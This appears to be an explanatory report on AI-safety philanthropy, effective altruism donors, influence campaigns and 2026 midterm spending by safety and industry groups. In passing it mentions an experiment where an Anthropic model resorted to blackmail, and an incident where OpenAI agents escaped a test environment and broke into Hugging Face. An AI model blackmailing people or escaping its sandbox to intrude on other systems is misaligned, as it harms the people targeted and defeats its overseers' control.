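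Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and lost jobs, were "not the ones the billionaires talk about". He added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

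### OpenAI's search for Musk's money

OpenAI had a narrower suspicion, that Musk was backing nonprofits that had criticised its plan to become a conventional for-profit business. Musk, who co-founded the company and later fell out with it, was suing to stop the change. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed several such nonprofits to find out whether he was backing them.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered his subpoena at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena also demanded his private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was promoting in California on AI companies' safety disclosures. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit "to intimidate their critics". Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said he would have answered "man I wish" if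 OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him. He said the company instead wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about its restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, which raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. The question was reasonable, and Musk did have an indirect connection to Encode, because he had given to the Future of Life Institute, which funds it. But Kwon gave no evidence that Musk had paid either group to attack OpenAI, and a state transparency bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, another OpenAI executive, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

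### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In spring 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, published a far larger number in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The group said that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. It also counted $611 million in political giving, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats.

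The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the $5.9 billion covers about six years. The figure combines charitable grants, lobbying and political money. Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes, including vaccine research and farm animal welfare, make up $3.9 billion of it. The organisation's known spending and commitments on AI up to the end of 2025 total about $850 million, a little over a fifth of that $3.9 billion, and most of the AI money was not for lobbying. Moskovitz and Tuna's lobbying fund made only about $3.8 million in AI grants in 2024.

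The choice of donors inflates the total further. Besides Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, the Bull Moose Project counted donations from Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who sits on Anthropic's board, and Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder. Hoffman is a major Democratic donor, but he was an early backer of OpenAI and has argued against slowing AI down. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of the $611 million in political giving, so more than three-quarters came from other people.

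Most of the $37.8 billion has not been given away yet. It depends on Anthropic's seven co-founders keeping their promises to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and on what their shares are worth when they sell. Those promises do not commit the money to AI safety groups.

The Bull Moose Project has also described its figures inconsistently. In the summary, 99.8 per cent is the Democratic share of all the political giving. But in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Aiden Buzzetti, the group's president, applied the same percentage only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The wider claim is doubtful because Bankman-Fried claimed in 2022 that he had secretly given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats. Buzzetti also wrote that the whole sum, rounded up to $6 billion, had gone to support "Democrats and left-wing causes", but it included funding for a malaria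 vaccine trial, which does not seem to fit that description.

*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, compared the report to a conspiracy theorist's board of red string and found its page on China weak. It also criticised the New York Post, which had publicised the figures and quoted Nathan Leamer of Build American AI without explaining who funded his group. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry super PACs whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

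The Bull Moose Project shares an address with the Conservative Partnership Institute and has financial connections to it. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. These links indicate the group's political alignment, but not who paid for the report.

### Paid creators, Humans First and the Tarbell Center

AI safety groups pay people to spread their message, some of them openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced video makers, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration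 got 1.6 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public".

Sponsorship does not always persuade the creator. Hank Green, whose science channel SciShow made an episode sponsored by ControlAI, still leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the material is sensational, though. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the company's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

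Industry groups buy influence in the same way. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a marketing agency working for Build American AI had offered creators deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The agency had approached her too.

Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. In March 2026 it brought Trump supporters and left-wing activists together in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the pro-Trump rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 of Trump's allies signed its letter asking him to have the government examine and approve powerful new models before release. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, accused the group of repackaging a regulatory programme to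 appeal to conservatives.

"We have not taken any money from him," Kremer told the Washington Examiner about Moskovitz, and said he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. She said she took up the issue because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. Schachtel is right about where Humans First came from, but its origin does not mean that Kremer's concern for children is insincere or that the signatures of Steve Bannon and the others are fake.

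The donors also pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and funds their salaries. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, listed NBC News, Bloomberg, Time and the Guardian among those newsrooms, and traced a significant part of the centre's money to Open Philanthropy. The centre is now expanding. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it would spend $10 million by the end of 2027, including on grants to newsrooms.

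A funder can affect coverage without interfering with any article. Paying more reporters to cover AI leads to more stories about AI, many of them about its dangers, since reporters generally look for problems. The arrangement also extends to coverage of this dispute, because Tarbell publishes Transformer, which tracks both sides' election spending. AI companies have ties to the press too, such as OpenAI's content partnership with The Washington Post, which produced the article on paid creators. Readers can judge such connections only if each story discloses them, as the Post's article did.

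### Coxon's resignation and the campaign against effective altruism

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that spread widely. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Ted Cruz, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's influence in 2024, called the risk "scary as hell".

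Critics soon attacked Coxon's motives. A commentator at The Daily Wire pointed out that he had been at Anthropic only briefly, and concluded that he must have joined intending to quit. His short tenure is a fair reason to ask how much he saw there, but longer-serving colleagues backed up what he said, and there is no evidence that he planned to quit when he joined.

The administration joined in the following week. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Trump said of the danger from AI, "the whole thing is a hoax", and Sacks revived the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration had its own reasons to play down the risk. It feared losing ground to China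 and thought a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares were holding up, according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

Outside groups made similar charges. The Foundation for Freedom Online, in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), likened AI safety researchers to the "censorship industry" it had long campaigned against. Part of its evidence was that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a few billionaires are in charge.

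Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation. He argued that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares, worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion by September 2026, had made everyone it funds dependent on the company's success. The potential conflict is real, but scaring senators into proposing a pause in AI development would be more likely to lower the share price than protect it. No congressional committee appears to have taken up his call, and Cruz's 2024 letters about staff on loan to federal agencies are still the closest to an official inquiry into the donors.

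At the end of October the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that Sacks once edited, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026) begins in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A week later 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter.

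Wang traced these organisers to effective altruism through their donors, past jobs and online accounts. SFF's support for Encode is a direct financial link, but other links are much weaker. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund, but he worked there in 2024 and 2025, well after FTX collapsed. The letter openly acknowledged the help of both nonprofits, and nobody in effective altruism could have planned the timing of OpenAI's security failure. Wang's evidence fits a simpler explanation, that advocates were ready to act when events helped their cause.

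Johnston, the watchdog whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, argued that the real coordination was on the other side. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) wrote that industry insiders and political groups were boosting the accounts that attacked people who warned about AI. In January, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, he had pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict chip exports to China.

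Matching posts are a reason to suspect a common script, but they don't show who wrote it or that anyone was paid. Johnston is also an interested party, though he conceded that "a large number of well-funded groups" were promoting the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserved scepticism. Together, he and Wang show that both camps organise, but not that the people who agreed with a campaign did so because of it.

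### Shared donors, coordination and public fear

The charge of manufactured fear conflates three questions: whether the groups share donors, whether they coordinate, and whether their money is why people are worried about AI.

Grant records and tax returns show that most of the lobbying groups get money from Tallinn or from Moskovitz and Tuna. There are exceptions. Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), has herself described Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco area, as volunteers without the usual billionaire backing.

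There is also some evidence of coordination. Weiss-Blatt found that the Future of Life Institute had given $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned about existential risk. Groups also organise joint letters, as most lobbies do. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, was pleased that its declaration of AI policy priorities had Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing", and nobody supposes that Moskovitz directs either of them. Polls can't show whether groups have a secret plan, but groups that read the same polls may drop the same failing messages and sound alike without one.

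Until mid-2026, polls mostly counted against Sacks's claim that the money caused the fear. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. Its survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Donors were rapidly increasing their spending at the time. Even Weiss-Blatt wrote in a 2026 issue of her newsletter, listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, that years of extinction narratives had "failed to resonate with the public".

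Researchers at the University of Zurich found that reading about existential threats from AI made people more afraid of them, though participants remained more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. The study had more than 10,000 British and American respondents, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). It is the best evidence that a campaign could frighten people, but it doesn't measure how many people saw donor-funded material or how long the effect lasted.

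Fear of extinction was much more visible by September 2026. A Politico poll that Forlini cited found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The result is not directly comparable with Seismic's survey, which covered other countries and asked a different question. The poll also followed the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's resignation and public warnings from Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it cannot separate the donors' influence from everything else people had heard. AI companies had been talking about catastrophe for years. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argued that they did so to distract from evidence of present harm and to avoid regulation, which is almost the reverse of Sacks's theory.

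Votes against data centres are even weaker evidence that donors manufactured fear of extinction. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The poll combined two issues that people may oppose for different reasons. Residents may oppose a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills without ever having thought about superintelligence. The Effective Altruism Forum post compared turnout of about 300 people at the world's largest AI safety protest with a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

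## 2025 and 2026: election money, Anthropic's role and critics inside the movement

Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation put large sums into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, the pro-industry network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025. A few months later, two former members of Congress, including ARI's Brad Carson, launched Public First Action to oppose it. Its largest known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which now funds much of the campaign for AI regulation.

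### How money moves through Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs: Public First, which is nonpartisan; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 the network also gave $3 million to another super PAC, which was backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, for Congress.

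Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In July it promised another $20 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Anthropic barred the group from using the February money to influence federal elections. The July restriction also covers candidates for state and local office. The group can still spend the money on lobbying and on advertisements about AI policy that don't ask people to vote for anyone.

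Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by spring 2026. Transformer could tell that the money came from unknown donors because Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor, and Anthropic's February restriction ruled out that use of its money. The figure covers only the first months of the campaign, and the total from unknown donors has probably grown since.

The restriction matters less than it appears to because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for a group's staff, polling and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's $40 million therefore probably helped the super PACs indirectly, even if none of it reached them.

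Some donors gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. Early donors included Jan Leike, then a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave $1 million.

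### The case for disclosure

Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, so its criticism of Public First Action is more telling than the same criticism from an industry group. It argued that voters have a right to know who is trying to influence them, and that a group whose top policy issue is "Accountability and Transparency" looks inconsistent when it hides its own backers. Transformer conceded that openness about AI models and openness about campaign money serve different purposes, but both let the public check what powerful organisations are doing.

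The comparison with Leading the Future was also unflattering, because that super PAC named all of its donors. However, it also funds its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not name its donors. There are other gaps in the super PAC's disclosure. Brockman and his wife gave in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI distance itself from their donations. Perplexity, an AI search company, may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

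Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was promoting the public's demand for safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". That explains why the group wanted to raise money, but not why it had to hide its source. Cohen thought the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and other political groups do the same. A better defence, which the group did not offer, would be that donors fear retaliation, since a donor might work for a company on the other side.

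### Gifts from AI company staff

Employees of AI companies also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic staff by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI staff gave about $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them appeared to work on safety.

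A person may give a candidate only $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so these sums are small beside a super PAC's. But candidates can spend them as they choose, on staff or rallies for instance, whereas a super PAC has to run its own advertisements without consulting the campaign. The Anthropic employees also concentrated their donations on a few races. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's main AI safety bill, received $186,000, and Wiener received more than $110,000.

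Anthropic said that its employees donate as private citizens. There is no evidence that the company directs them, and they don't all favour one party. Tom Brown, a co-founder, has recently begun giving to Republican causes, according to *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). Even so, a candidate whose top donors work at one company has a reason to listen to it. The company also announced its own PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, which raises money from staff. By late May it had collected $119,019 but had not chosen any candidates.

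### Which side spent more

The published totals differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

By 6 November, super PACs had spent $44.4 million on the side of AI safety and $27.9 million on the side of the industry, according to Gage, who used figures from Transformer's tracker of election filings. This is the best comparison because it applies one method to both sides, but it covers only reported spending for or against candidates. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, presumably because they included other costs.

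The $48 million figure in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) covers both safety groups and individual donors, such as researchers who gave directly to candidates. That is why it can be higher than Gage's total despite being three weeks older.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger number, over $180 million. The centre, which wants to end unlimited election spending, counted donations to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors, including money not yet spent, and treated Anthropic as part of the industry. If its total includes both of Anthropic's gifts, removing them leaves about $140 million, still several times what pro-industry super PACs spent on candidates.

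*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) provides a rough check on the $72.3 million that Gage reports for both sides of the AI dispute. It put spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which crypto accounted for $170 million, leaving about $80 million, which is close to Gage's figure.

AI safety groups spent at least as much as the industry on the 2026 elections, although the industry initially pledged more and safety leaders have long said that it outspends them. Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million pledged, then reported no new donations in the third quarter and still had over $20 million in October. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

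On lobbying, though, five technology giants spent nearly $69 million at the federal level in 2022, while ARI, one of the larger safety groups, spent $1.36 million on advocacy and lobbying in 2024. This ratio of about fifty to one exaggerates the imbalance on AI, because the years differ and the companies also lobbied on taxes, competition and other issues. But the gap is so large that the companies very likely still spend more on AI lobbying than the safety groups do.

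### Guardrails Alliance and the populists

Not all of the $44.4 million came from people who fear human extinction. Gage distinguishes Public First from two groups she calls "AI populists", Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which think the main problem is who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from technology workers, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. By October it had raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and 501(c)(4), according to Curi. Two Democratic operatives, Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, lead Tomorrow Together.

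Public First seeks support from both parties and wants binding rules for the most advanced developers. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI industry money "politically toxic", and its director, Shaunna Thomas, urged Democrats to take up the issue boldly. Some Democrats complained that the group could help elect Republicans who are less likely to regulate AI by opposing members of the Democratic Party.

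This matters for the charge that a few donors control the movement, because a teachers' union can conclude that AI companies have too much power without Moskovitz's or Tallinn's influence. Counting its money together with Anthropic's as "AI safety spending" makes the alliance look larger and more unified than it is.

### What the election money achieved

The most expensive race was Bores's Democratic primary in New York. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and Public First's network together spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Hashim and Irwin attribute $8.2 million of that to Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, so Public First's side would have spent about $13 million. Bores, who supported AI regulation, lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

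Leading the Future then lost all three competitive general election races it entered. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" in a statement quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Carson said "We showed our might" in defence of the effort.

The results don't show that the money had much effect. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the Democrats Public First backed won while most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect if its spending had made no difference. The main Republican exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, but crypto groups had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

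Gage credits the two populist groups with defeating all 11 of their targets. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted, so the 11 targets were ten different people, nearly all of them Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is better evidence of the groups' influence because the national swing can't explain it, though one race proves little.

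Election money can also influence politicians who never become targets. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because he feared a rich and ruthless opponent would scare candidates into silence. By this measure, the safety side may have done better. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests it was not scaring Congress away from regulation. But public anger over data centres and the summer's incidents with runaway AI agents could have produced the same change without super PACs.

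Some supporters of AI regulation disliked Public First's choice of races. A reader commenting on Transformer's article complained that the group was funding pro-Trump Republicans with no real commitment to AI safety and alienating the left by spending in divisive primaries. The losses in November make that strategy look worse, but passing a law in the Senate will probably require some Republican support.

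### Anthropic's shares and the money to come

The donors' financial ties to Anthropic predate these elections. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. A nonprofit now holds Moskovitz and Tuna's stake, but their spokesperson did not name it, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many of the company's 5,300 employees are also newly rich, though they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early staff had a strong incentive to give because Anthropic offered to match their donations three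 to one.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The money would also be spread across all philanthropic causes. But if 1 per cent went to lobbying for AI rules, that would be about $400 million a year, more than a hundred times what Moskovitz and Tuna's Action Fund gave to AI groups in 2024.

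Stan worried that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, and Redwood is one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If more of this kind of philanthropy comes from AI shares, a watchdog whose findings lead to strict regulation could shrink its own future budget. The Redwood case is a weak test of this concern because OpenAI is Anthropic's competitor, and a damaging report about Anthropic would be a better one.

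### Is effective altruism too close to the companies?

On the day Anthropic listed, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead.

The financial half of this argument does not require bad faith. Suppose that a thousand Anthropic employees each give to the AI safety groups they find most sensible. They have spent years among colleagues who think that building advanced AI carefully is better than not building it, so they may favour groups that test models or propose reporting rules over groups that want to stop development. The groups that want to stop development could then end up short of money without anyone ordering it, and their staff may also notice which opinions attract donations.

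Several facts count against this. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, yet he wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. His fund also supports Encode, which helped organise the July letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Those policies would constrain Anthropic too. AI company employees are not unanimous either, and some signed that letter. Berger has said he does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new philanthropy, which would leave room for funders with other views.

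But a rule that slows every company equally is easier for an Anthropic shareholder to support than one that stops Anthropic. Tallinn's fund listed no grant to PauseAI US in 2025. The Future of Life Institute can more easily oppose all the companies, because Buterin's gift gave it reserves that do not depend on Anthropic's shares.

The philosophical half of Williams's argument is that people who believe AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity might accept an outcome that most people would consider a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks made a similar accusation in the same magazine, AI Frontiers, warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Hendrycks's organisation has taken money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, but this has not stopped him from attacking ideas that are popular among the people they fund.

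Jacob Davis argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that the effective altruism movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. His article, *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), drew attention to Manifund, a fundraising body that had hired Caroline Ellison, an effective altruist convicted of fraud over the collapse of FTX. The hiring was also controversial within the movement. Davis's criticism has some force in AI safety, where many grantees share friends and former employers with their funders. It fits the movement's largest donors less well. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to health charities in poor countries, to $1 billion.

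### The complaint that lobbying gets too little

People who lobby for AI safety often make the opposite complaint, that big donors neglect them. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that wanted Congress to pass strong safety legislation, closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had argued in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that funders were paying for too much research and too little advocacy, leaving nobody to promote good policy ideas in Congress. He was seeking donations for his own group at the time, and donors may have turned it down because they doubted its strategy or results.

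The grant records support his general point. Lobbying groups received just under 5 per cent of SFF's 2025 round. In 2024 the Action Fund made about $3.8 million in AI grants, equal to roughly 2 per cent of the $168 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI that year. The tax rules on lobbying explain part of the gap. Funders' caution may explain more of it, because clumsy lobbying can do more harm than a weak research paper by turning a senator against the whole cause.

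The money from Anthropic's listing may not correct the imbalance. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund, but has ruled out using the fund for lobbying or political giving. Employees who want a tax deduction will have to give to charities, which can lobby only within limits. Funding for AI safety research could therefore grow greatly while groups like Green-Lowe's still struggle to pay their staff.
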